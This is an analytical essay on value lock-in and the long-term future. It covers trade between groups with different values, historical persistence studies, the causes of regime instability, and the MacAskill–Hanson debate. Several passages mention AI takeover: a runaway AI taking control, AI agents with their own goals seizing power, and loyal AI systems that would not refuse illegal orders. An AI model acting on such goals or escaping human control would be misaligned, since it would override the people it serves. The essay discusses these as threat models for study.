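People with different values can often trade instead of fighting over everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future if good futures are hard to achieve. For example, a group with ordinary ideas about the good life might be happy with the Milky Way, while another might want to create as much happiness as possible and not care where. If the first group took our galaxy and the second took the rest, both could get nearly everything they wanted.

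Suppose there is one near galaxy and nine far ones. A values the near galaxy at 100 and each far one at 1, perhaps because A wants to live close to Earth. B values all ten galaxies equally, at 10 each.

| Who owns what | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns half of every galaxy | 54.5 | 50 |
| A owns the near galaxy, B the nine far ones | 100 | 90 |
| A owns everything | 109 | 0 |
| B owns everything | 0 | 100 |

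By swapping halves, A gives up far galaxies worth only 4.5 to it and gains 50, while B gives up 5 and gains 45.

The swap doesn't require equal power. Suppose North has A's values and owns eight-ninths of every galaxy, while South has B's values and owns the other ninth. Before they trade, North's share is worth 96.9 to North, and South's is worth 11.1 to South. If North takes the whole near galaxy and South takes the rest, they get 100 and 90. Trade can't usually turn a ninth of the territory into nine-tenths, but it can here because North cares so little about distant galaxies. In this example, South needs to own a little over 8 per cent of each galaxy for North to prefer the full swap.

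If North owns everything, South has nothing to offer for the far galaxies, and North uses them for its own minor purposes. A kind ruler could still give them away. North would lose only 9 by giving South 90, so it would do this if it cared about South's wishes even a ninth as much as its own. But a ruler who isn't kind has no reason to give them away, which is one of MacAskill's main objections to dictatorship.

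Concentrated power also makes it less likely that anyone with good values is present to bargain. If one person in a thousand would come to hold the right view after reflection, a ruling group of ten people picked at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. If power were shared among a million people picked the same way, about a thousand of them would come to hold that view.

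Groups might also trade because some are more patient than others, or more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already hold. They might also share the same territory. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could create a society that is both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI might make such deals much easier to find and enforce.

Trade helps least when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If A also valued every galaxy at 10, an equal split would give each side 50, and no swap could improve on it. Similar values can make a deal harder. Two groups that want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have little to offer each other, while either could easily trade with a group that wants to protect wild planets.

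The starting shares then matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, such altruists might make up one in a hundred of the people who would always want more galaxies. If so, the altruists would begin with about 1 per cent of that group's resources, and trade might not add much.

Threats could ruin all of this. Suppose A owns the near galaxy and one far one, together worth 101 to A, and B owns the other eight, worth 80 to B. A threatens to fill its far galaxy with suffering, which A doesn't mind and B rates at minus 60, unless B hands over five galaxies. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A ends up with 100 and B with 20. If B agrees, A ends up with 106 and B with 30. Either way, B is much worse off than if A had never made the threat.

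On many moral views, a small amount of extreme suffering outweighs a large amount of happiness, so even a few such threats could make the whole future bad. Decent groups would also be less willing to make threats and might lose most of their territory to groups that made them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely and aren't sure a legal system could reliably prevent threats and still be acceptable to everyone. Little public research exists, partly because explaining how to make effective threats could encourage people to make them.

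MacAskill has become more optimistic, partly because of these arguments about trade. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. A bad first mover could still cause a great loss of value, even if it keeps humanity alive.

### Who would fill the space otherwise

If humanity disappeared, another species from Earth or aliens might settle our part of the universe. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill gives a better than even chance that another species would build a technological civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If that chance and the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive are each one half, the probability that our region stays empty is a quarter.

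This changes the case for preventing extinction. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, saving humanity is worth only about a quarter of what it would be worth if nothing replaced us. Saving humanity is worth more if they would be much worse, and the long-term case could reverse if they would be better. MacAskill suspects that most readers expect them to be worse. Nobody has observed either kind of replacement, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about convergence apply as much to the descendants of chimpanzees or raccoons as to ours.

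An AI system that took over would also expand into space. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* expects the values of such systems to be much more random than those of living things, which share a history of natural selection and culture. Many people therefore think that whether humans or AI take control matters far more than which human government does. MacAskill replies that anyone willing to compare human and AI control should also be willing to compare human governments, for instance by asking whether an American-led future would be better than a Chinese-led one.

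MacAskill and Moorhouse question the usual view that humans would agree with one another after enough thought, but AI systems and aliens would not. They find it more plausible that all three groups would agree, or that none would. If nothing in the world leads minds to the right values, shared human nature is too vague to make people agree on exactly which future is best. If something does, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of pleasure, it might lead AI systems and aliens to the same values.

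MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even people who doubt convergence should mostly act as if agreement is possible, rather than grab as much power as they can. In their example, you have a billionth of the world's power, no one will ever share your values, and the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good as if you ruled alone. If you spend your life multiplying your power by a hundred, you raise the future's value to about a millionth. If reflective minds do tend to agree, the future is worth far more, and ordinary efforts to improve it could easily achieve a bigger gain. This argument works for private citizens, but much less well for a government or company that could win the race, since it might go from a quarter of the world's power to nearly all of it.

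Such an actor's decision depends on how bad its rival's future would be compared with an accident. Suppose North rates a future under its own control at 100 and one under a runaway AI system at 10. If North proceeds carefully, it and South are equally likely to go first. If North rushes, its own chance rises to 60 per cent and South's falls to 30, but a runaway AI system has a 10 per cent chance of taking over.

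| How North rates a future led by South | Expected value if North is careful | Expected value if North rushes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 88 |
| 60 | 80 | 79 |
| 20 | 60 | 67 |

North should be careful if it expects South to reflect, trade and leave room for others. Rushing is the better choice only if North rates a future led by South below 55, meaning it thinks South's victory would be more than half as bad as losing control to a machine. South will do the same calculation about North, so either government would give the other a reason to rush by frightening it.

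## What past settlement and institutions show about persistence

People have settled new land and founded institutions many times before, so history offers some evidence about how long early arrivals keep their influence.

### First settlers and later arrivals

In 1973 the American geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed the "doctrine of first effective settlement", quoted in Saint-Andre's *The Anglosphere in America*. It holds that the first group to build a self-sustaining society in a territory has a crucial effect on the area's later culture, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". A few hundred early colonists can matter more than tens of thousands of immigrants arriving a few generations later.

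Zelinsky's main example is the north-eastern United States. Huge numbers of people later came there from the rest of Europe, but Zelinsky thought British culture remained its cultural foundation. The colonists did not simply reproduce Britain, though. Quakers, Congregationalists and other religious dissenters were far more common among them than among those who stayed in Britain. Zelinsky also thought that moving a long way changes people's culture, however hard they try to prevent it. Likewise, if a government sent people to another star, the first society there might resemble the volunteers more than the government.

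The same region shows that first arrivals can be displaced. *The History of Urban Life* notes that people had lived in the Americas for more than ten thousand years before Europeans came, with self-sufficient economies and vast trade networks. By Zelinsky's standard, their settlements were clearly effective. Yet many American Indians died of smallpox or measles before they ever met a European, and *An Outline of American Geography* reports that the newcomers usually killed the rest or forced them onto reservations.

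Zelinsky's doctrine treats invaders who dislodge an earlier population as the new first settlers. It also ignores colonies that failed, such as Walter Raleigh's in North Carolina. It therefore claims only that first settlers shape a place's culture unless they die out or are driven away. This is much weaker than what a first mover in space would need to lock in its control. It suggests that newcomers who join an existing society mostly adapt to it, but not that the society can keep out newcomers who want to replace it. Settlers around another star might also face later arrivals with centuries of better technology.

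*Persistence* (Voth, 2020) describes a study suggesting that some of what lasts is carried by people rather than tied to places. Countries where organised states have existed for longer tend to be richer today, and the link is much stronger when researchers count the states that people's ancestors lived under, wherever those were. Most Americans, for instance, descend from people who lived under old states in Europe, although the land they live on had no organised state until recently.

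Places can also keep some features after their people have gone. The Soviet Union took the German city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, in 1945, and its German inhabitants fled or were expelled. Yet researchers who compared 1925 with 2010 found broadly similar patterns of self-employment within each industry. They suggest that the new residents learned what kinds of business could succeed there and told their children. Voth thinks the location and surviving factories and infrastructure are a more likely explanation. If so, a conqueror of North's stars might keep North's industrial layout for centuries without sharing any of its values.

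### Measuring the influence of the past

*Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta 2022) counts 75 articles in ten leading economics journals since 2001 that look for the historical roots of present economic outcomes. One of the best known is *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010), about the forced labour system that the Spanish government ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, while communities just across the boundary sent nobody.

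Dell compared districts on either side of a stretch of this boundary where altitude and ethnic make-up were about the same. Records from just before 1573 also show no differences in taxes or population there, so the mita probably caused any sharp difference at the boundary today. Dell found that households on the mita side consume about 25 per cent less, and that stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common.

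Dell points to land ownership to explain how the mita's effects persisted after it ended two centuries ago. The colonial government wanted the mita workers for itself, so it restricted large private estates inside the mita area. Outside that area, estate owners had secure titles to their land and enough political influence to get roads built. Inside it, the Peruvian state later abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed. The roads are still there, although the government broke up the estates in the 1970s.

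The officials who set up the mita wanted silver and did not plan its effects on Peru's roads in 2010. Their decision had lasting effects even though their aims did not last. A first mover might likewise change the distant future a great deal without steering it towards anything it valued.

Evidence about values themselves is more mixed. Voth cites a German study in which parents' answers to questions about trust and risk explain 7 to 11 per cent of the variation in their children's answers. If parents were the only influence, and each generation copied the last equally well, grandparents' answers would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in their grandchildren's. The real resemblance may fade more slowly, because children also learn from schools and neighbours, and Voth notes that some inherited traits may show up only in certain circumstances. But on these figures, parents alone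 could not keep a society's values stable for centuries.

Germany also shows how hard it is to tell what a regime has changed. Germans who grew up under communism are more likely to favour redistribution than those who grew up in the West, and one study estimates that the gap will take one or two generations to close. But even before 1945, fewer people in the East went to church, more women had jobs, and the Communists won more votes, so forty years of dictatorship may have mainly preserved an older difference.

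An old hostility can also disappear and return. Ottoman armies plundered many Austrian towns in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but for most of the twentieth century those towns were no more right-wing than others. They became more right-wing than others after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union. Politicians had revived a memory that had long had little effect on voting, so someone who compared only the attacks and the recent votes might wrongly infer more than 300 years of unbroken hostility.

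### Could the maps be misleading?

Most persistence studies compare a map of the past with a map of the present. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, objects that neighbouring places tend to be alike, so both maps contain large patches of high and low values, some of which will line up by chance. A standard test counts every town as separate evidence, even though ten neighbouring towns may provide little more evidence than one.

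Kelly demonstrated the problem with simulated data, scattering 200 points over a square, generating two unrelated patchy patterns, and testing whether one predicted the other. When there is no real effect, the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) should be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time. In Kelly's simulations, this happened about 20 per cent of the time when the similarity between neighbours faded out over a tenth of the square's width, and nearly half the time when it faded out over three-tenths.

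Kelly then took 27 published studies and replaced either the historical variable or the modern outcome with artificial noise. If noise predicts modern incomes as well as a medieval event does, the medieval event may not explain them. Only about a quarter of the results held up.

Voth, who had co-written one of these studies, replied that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest calculation in each paper, to which researchers usually add controls for geography. For example, in the simplest version of a study linking Protestantism to better education in nineteenth-century Prussia, noise did better than the real variable 56 per cent of the time. With the full controls, including one for each of 35 districts, that figure fell to 1 per cent. Voth also thought an existing correction, devised by the economist Timothy Conley, was good enough.

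Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* (2020) checked 25 studies for broad geographical trends and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) then tested a leading result from each of 30 studies, this time with the original controls included, which largely answers Voth's main complaint. It also found that Conley's earlier correction still lets through too many false results when places resemble one another over long distances. Conley and Kelly's new method adds flexible controls for geographical trends and groups the places into a few large blocks. With this method, only two of the 30 results were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more were significant at 10 per cent.

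Dell's result did not pass this test. If the mita had no effect, there would still be a 19 per cent chance of seeing one at least as strong as Dell found. For the Prussian study the figure is 12 per cent. But most of the tests used only four blocks, which raises the t-statistic required from about 2 to 3.2, so real effects can easily fail. Conley and Kelly stress that the influence of history might be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

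Dell had already warned that the household survey was too small to support very flexible models. The data on children's heights cover about four times as many districts, and the history of land ownership plausibly explains how the damage lasted. The mita is still reasonable evidence of an effect lasting two centuries, but the 25 per cent figure is much less certain than it first appeared.

Selective publication is a separate problem. Comparing 20 historical events with 20 modern outcomes gives 400 pairs, and about 20 will pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. Voth observes that there are good reasons to expect more traditional views of women in places that once persecuted more witches, yet no published paper reports such a link. Perhaps somebody looked for one, found nothing and did not publish the result.

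Studies that follow people instead of comparing places avoid some of these difficulties. Research on the American frontier, using unusual first names as a rough sign of individualism, found that families who moved there gave their children increasingly unusual names. Hanson's model of space settlement relies on selection among settlers who already differ, but life on the American frontier also seems to have changed the people who went.

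### Pioneers in business

Business provides many more cases of first movers, though over much shorter periods. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* describes 1980s research that found lasting advantages for market pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product. Much of that research was based on surveys of existing businesses, which left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. It also relied on managers to say who had been first, and managers of a successful firm might easily believe that their own firm was.

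In 1993, the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to correct both errors by identifying pioneers from sources written when each market began and including those that later failed. Branding Strategy Insider's *5 Keys To Building Enduring Market Leaders* reports that 47 per cent of the pioneers in their study failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 per cent and still led in only 11 per cent of product categories. If that average counts failed firms as having no share, the survivors averaged about 19 per cent.

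The most successful firms entered after the pioneer and took the lead while the market was still growing quickly. They rarely failed, and their average market share was about three times that of pioneers. Tellis and Golder later credited their success to vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and good use of existing assets.

These results depend partly on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copiers, but it could be called the pioneer if the market were only plain-paper copiers. The first mover in space would be similarly ambiguous if one bloc was first to mine asteroids and another was first to build a Dyson swarm.

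Customers can switch to a better brand, but a star system's owner may be able to keep rivals out by force. The business evidence is therefore of little use for judging whether a first mover could hold its territory. It is more relevant to earlier stages, when a rival can still overtake the first mover with a better machine or a faster craft.

### Why past regimes fell

Settlers, firms and governments lose their position for many reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* groups the causes of past instability under four headings, without claiming that the list is complete.

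Foreign intervention is the most obvious reason regimes end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals unless it encountered an alien civilization.

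New technology can change which values succeed. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a new invention could overturn a power that already dominated the world and had plenty of loyal AI systems, because the invention would have to give one set of values an enormous advantage.

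Rebellions succeed either when soldiers or police join the rebels or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to defeat the forces that stay loyal. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal machines would prevent the first, and a large enough advantage in power over the rebels would prevent the second.

The fourth cause is ageing and succession. Caplan thinks it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing, which weakens the popular argument that immortality would make tyranny permanent. The two views are compatible because a ruling party can survive its leader's death and still change direction under the next leader.

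A simple model shows why the gain might be so small. Suppose that a ruler has a constant 2.1 per cent chance each year of dying or becoming incapable through ageing, and a constant yearly risk of being overthrown. The average length of rule is then one divided by the total yearly risk.

| Yearly risk of overthrow | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 12 years | 16 years |
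| 1% | 32 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 45 years | 1,000 years |

The top row is chosen to match Sandberg's four years. Immortality hardly lengthens reigns when overthrow is common, because most rulers lose power before they grow old, but it lengthens them far more when overthrow is rare and ageing ends most reigns. Sandberg's estimate is therefore good evidence that immortality alone is not enough to cause lock-in, but poor evidence about an immortal ruler who also has a perfectly loyal army.

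Finnveden and colleagues conclude that past instability isn't strong evidence against future stability, because all four causes of that instability might disappear. Whether they could depends on technology that no past regime had.

### Did abolition have to happen?

Persistent path-dependence also requires that an event could easily have gone otherwise. MacAskill's main historical example, in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, is the abolition of slavery. Slavery had existed in many societies and was still profitable when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown's work, MacAskill argues that abolition depended heavily on a moral campaign in which Quakers played a leading part. Without that campaign, an industrial world might have kept slavery.

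The historian Eric Williams had given a different explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less important to the economy and industrialists came to oppose the colonies' trading privileges. If that is right, abolition would probably have come without the Quakers. Another historian, Seymour Drescher, later challenged Williams with evidence that the British slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade.

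Drescher's evidence makes a purely economic explanation of abolition less convincing, which supports MacAskill. But it doesn't show that abolition would never have happened otherwise, since another movement might have arisen fifty or a hundred years later. That delay would have been a catastrophe for the people enslaved in the meantime, but it might not matter to the state of the world a million years later unless values became fixed before the second movement succeeded. If a slaveholding power had built an institution run by AGI during the delay, slavery might have become permanent.

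### Beyond the historical record

Even the longest-lasting of these effects are very short by the standards of space settlement. Voth reports that differences in countries' income per person in 1500 still explain 20 per cent of the differences in 1998. If a fifth of the remaining influence survived each further 500 years, only one part in ten million would be left after 5,000 years. But that calculation assumes influence will keep fading at the same rate, which people who expect lock-in deny. Technology has kept changing throughout recorded history, so nobody has observed a society at technological maturity.

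Iceland is one of the few good examples historians have of people settling empty land. When Norse settlers began to arrive around 870, they found hardly anyone there. Their descendants still speak a language close to theirs, but the Icelanders adopted Christianity after about 130 years and accepted the rule of the Norwegian king after less than 400.

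## How likely lock-in is

No society has ever locked in its values for a million years, so nobody can work out the chance of lock-in from past cases. Estimates depend on arguments about what people will want, what they will be able to build, and how soon. Someone who calls lock-in "likely" could mean any of four things:

- Lock-in is possible.
- It will happen sooner or later, if civilisation lasts long enough.
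- It will happen this century.
- People can predict which actions today would improve the outcome.

Reliable storage, loyal AI staff and easily defended territory are evidence only that lock-in is possible. A society could have all three and still not lock in its future, because nobody wanted to. Lock-in could also result from something that happens in 50,000 years, in which case no government or company of today would be the first mover that matters. Even if events before 2100 settle the future, it might be impossible to predict whether a particular law or donation will help.

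### The steady-chance argument

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a simple reason to believe the second claim. If society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent a century, the chance that it will have entered one is 63 per cent after 10,000 years and more than 99.99 per cent after 100,000.

This assumes that a society never leaves a stable state once it has entered one. Suppose instead that an open society has a chance *a* of entering a stable state each century, and a society in a stable state has a chance *b* of leaving it. In the long run, entries and exits balance, and the share of time that society spends in stable states is

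*a* / (*a* + *b*).

The table keeps *a* at 1 per cent.

| Chance of leaving each century | Average stay | Long-run share of time in stable states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 years | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 99% |
| 0 | for ever | 100% |

In the top row, society is open most of the time, with an occasional thousand-year empire. Even in the 91 per cent row, regimes last 100,000 years on average, well short of the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues require for value lock-in.

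A supporter can reply that some stable states are much harder to leave than others. Suppose society leaves most of them after about 1,000 years, but one in every hundred is permanent. Society will then enter and leave temporary ones until it happens to enter a permanent one, which takes about 1.1 million years on average.

But people may get better at avoiding permanent regimes, and the steady-chance argument fails if the chance of entering one falls fast enough. For example, if that chance starts at 1 per cent a century and halves every thousand years, there is an 86 per cent chance that society never enters one.

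Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this. They argue that if stable states are fairly likely now and later become permanently unlikely, something must have stabilised already, such as a constitution that reliably stops would-be dictators. This is a good point, but it makes the second claim much weaker, because "lock-in" would now include a society that had made tyranny permanently difficult and left everything else open, which many people who worry about lock-in hope for.

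The argument also does not support the third claim. If the chance of lock-in is a steady 1 per cent a century, then the chance this century is 1 per cent. Anyone who thinks it is much higher needs a reason to think this century is unusual.

### Why people might choose it

Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

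These cases are good evidence that people in power want to entrench their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Mary's policy, for example, ended soon after her death. MacAskill argues that the desire is common and that AGI would supply the means earlier rulers lacked.

Even a moderate government may want lock-in. Power makes almost any goal easier to protect, so a government that has secured its position for ten years has a reason to secure it for another ten. MacAskill notes that declining to do so could even look morally reckless, because a liberal government that leaves the future open accepts some risk that fascists will one day take over.

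*AGI and Lock-in* adds several groups that might want stability for other reasons. Libertarians might want a permanent ban on interfering with people's freedom. People who are very unsure what the future should be like might want to guarantee their descendants good conditions for thinking about it. Nearly everyone might want to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. These motives make some kind of lasting institution likely, but they are weaker evidence for value lock-in, because none of these groups needs to fix a complete set of values.

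Cost would be less of an obstacle in a very rich society. Suppose running a highly stable world order costs $10 trillion a year. That is a tenth of world output today, but it would be only a thousandth if output grew a hundredfold. People who already have everything they want might gladly pay it. The reason to pay is even stronger for those who always want more resources and care about the distant future as much as the present, because most of the resources they could ever use are in space and someone has to make sure they are used well.

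Finnveden and colleagues think agreement between rivals is a much larger obstacle than money, though treaties enforced by AI might reduce it.

### Why a fast transition could make leaders seek stability

The best reason to expect lock-in soon is that leaders might need very stable institutions to survive. AGI could think much faster than people, and so speed up the inventions and political changes that cause wars and shifts in power. If it sped them up tenfold, a president who expects to live another 40 years would face as much upheaval as the world normally produces in 400. To stay safe for that long, the president would need institutions that could have lasted for centuries at the old pace.

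Such institutions have large fixed costs. For instance, governments would have to set up central enforcement of international agreements and reorganise themselves so that they could continually check the AI systems they depend on. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that once governments had paid these costs, it might be cheap to make the arrangements last ten or a hundred times longer.

MacAskill adds that many measures against real dangers would also protect whoever was in charge. If AI made it easy to design biological weapons, a government would have a good reason to watch everyone closely, and it could use the same surveillance to detect plots against itself. Longer lifespans would strengthen the motive for lock-in, because a ruler who might live for a thousand years has a selfish reason to care who holds power centuries from now.

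Faster change would make stability more desirable but also harder to achieve. The president in the example faces 400 years' worth of new weapons, ideologies and ambitious rivals, and might lose power in the first ten. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that each further increase in stability could require more resources than the last. A strong wish for security is therefore a reason to expect many attempts at lock-in, but it doesn't show how many would succeed.

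### MacAskill's estimate for this century

MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from humanity.

A one-third cut in expected variance doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds today. Expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the question completely, and the odds otherwise stay even. It also falls by about a third if events shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, without settling the question. The second case involves no dramatic moment, so people living through it might not notice.

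MacAskill presents the figure as a personal view and supports it with a chain of judgements. He thinks AGI will very probably arrive this century, and that advanced AI is more likely than not to cause explosive growth in technology and industry. He considers it fairly likely that this growth would leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and the leader would then probably protect its position. If defence has the advantage over attack, shares of the stars would persist by default.

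Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did when MacAskill wrote this in August 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that there is a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Forecasts of earlier AGI only slightly raise the chance of lock-in this century. Suppose AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 60 per cent chance of causing explosive growth. Suppose also that such growth has a 60 per cent chance of concentrating power, and that whoever gains power has a 50 per cent chance of entrenching it permanently. The chance of lock-in by this route is then about 16 per cent. Raising the chance of AGI by 2100 to 99 per cent increases it to only about 18 per cent. The forecasts mainly affect how much time people have to prepare, and most of the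 disagreement is about the later steps.

### Institutions that change slowly

MacAskill's argument relies on many new technologies arriving quickly, perhaps within years or decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society to change more slowly. They agree that advanced AI is transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

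A court, an army or a power company can't reorganise every week just because better software is available. If this slows the pace of change, leaders will have less reason to seek emergency powers, and other countries will have more time to copy the leading country or form alliances against it.

Even slow change might be fast enough for lock-in this century. A transition that took 50 years would be over well before 2100. A small group that wanted to seize power might also need to reorganise only its own country's police and army, without waiting for hospitals and schools to adopt AI. Dominating the rest of the world would be harder, because the group would also need factories, fuel, ports and the cooperation of foreign suppliers, and each of these could slow it down.

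Kapoor and colleagues also call existing institutions an important source of stability but argue that these institutions need serious reform. The slowness that protects a society from a sudden seizure of power could therefore also preserve its present faults.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever* that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed. They think the main question about lock-in is how such an institution could arise, which is more a political question than a technological one.

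Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to lock-in if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to stop anyone from gaining enough power to impose it. People accept losing an election because they expect another chance, so they would have little reason to agree to an arrangement that removed it. Rivals could use AI to enforce a permanent bargain, but they can already make contracts, laws and treaties that vary in strength and duration, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that rivals would choose the strongest and longest-lasting kind.

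The absence of a dominant institution so far is not strong evidence against lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that a world government has been technologically feasible for only a short time. Constitutional checks also work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and loyal AI systems might not refuse. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have their own goals, which would bring them into conflict with the leaders who rely on them. But in that case the danger is that the AI systems take power themselves.

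Their objection is strongest against a peaceful route in which most of the world's powers deliberately set up a permanent authority. It is weaker against a coup, a victory by a non-democratic country, or an irreversible division of the stars.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the first division of resources would be final, either. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but Standard Oil and U.S. Steel don't dominate world markets today. Trade tends to move resources to the people who can use them best. Hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the US did with Standard Oil. These forces could be powerful in the early decades of space industry, but they would weaken at technological maturity. Nobody could then invent a substitute for a star's energy, and a government could break up an owner's holdings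 only if it could overcome the owner's defences.

### Hanson's response to MacAskill

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* claims that events in the next few centuries could permanently determine humanity's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that the book confuses two ways values could stop changing. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values everywhere. In the other, long competition in a stable environment gradually selects the most successful values, without anyone taking over.

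Only a takeover gives early leaders lasting control, and Hanson thinks the book describes just one scenario that could produce one. In that scenario, sometimes called "foom", a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long considered this unlikely. The book says slower scenarios are dangerous too, but Hanson complains that it doesn't show how they would lead to permanent control.

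MacAskill's later essay partly fills that gap, because it relies on accelerating growth across whole economies and doesn't require one AI system to leap ahead. But that route, which Davidson examined, requires a very large acceleration, followers who can't copy fast enough, and allies who stay together. Hanson can reasonably doubt any of these. The dispute is now about how fast an economy can grow rather than how fast one AI system can improve, and nobody has observed the growth rates it depends on.

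Hanson also doubts that any group stays the same for long. A reader of the review described how firms decay as their founders leave, their special knowledge is lost or diluted, and success makes them arrogant, bureaucratic and complacent. If a world government decayed in the same way, its rulers might lose control without a rebellion.

AGI could prevent some of this decay. An AI copy of a founder could stay indefinitely, and an institution could store its special knowledge exactly. Complacency is harder to prevent, because each rule that officials add may seem sensible at the time, and resetting the staff doesn't remove the rules. But firms that decay usually disappear because competitors take their customers. A decaying world government would have no competitors, so it might govern badly for a very long time. The tendency of institutions to decay is therefore stronger evidence that a locked-in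 future would go badly than that it would end soon.

The review also points out that a power dominating the Earth would eventually face competition from aliens, perhaps in about a billion years, but a billion years is long enough to count as lock-in.

MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity would debate what is good before doing anything irreversible, and considered rules to stop any one country from becoming too dominant. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce such a pause could also make its own values permanent. Competition may eventually make values converge, but Hanson guesses that regulators would make them converge much faster.

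MacAskill had recognised part of this problem and called it the lock-in paradox: people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If nobody limits competition, the most aggressive ideologies may win and suppress the others. So each of them has identified a real danger in the other's policy. Which danger is greater depends on how easily people could remove a regulator that went wrong, and that might be very hard if the regulator had loyal AI police.

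### The wash-out objection

Many people accept that today's events will affect the distant future but think that nothing anyone does now will change its expected value much. A small change in the weather, for example, may alter who is born, and after a thousand years history may look completely different, but nobody can say in advance whether it will be better or worse.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The ball rolls back and forth on the grass, where a small push soon stops mattering, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Although most pushes have no lasting and predictable effect, one that makes the ball more likely to drop into one hole than another can.

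Human extinction is their clearest example of a hole. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, the system would save 50 million of them on average, at $400 each. The 100 trillion figure assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people born each century.

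Greaves and colleagues thought humanity had only a tiny chance of evolving again after extinction. MacAskill's 2025 view that another species might well take humanity's place is compatible with that, but it makes the long-run effects of extinction look less persistent. If such a basic judgement can look less secure within four years, we should be even less confident about whether a particular constitution will help people in a million years.

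*What We Owe the Future* similarly compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which eventually cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three of the assumptions behind this comparison contentious: that society is unusually easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from early flexibility to later rigidity.

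Both analogies show how an early effect could last, but they assume that there are stable states to settle into or that the world will become hard to change. They also leave out a practical difficulty, which is that someone may know lock-in is near without knowing which outcome their actions will favor.

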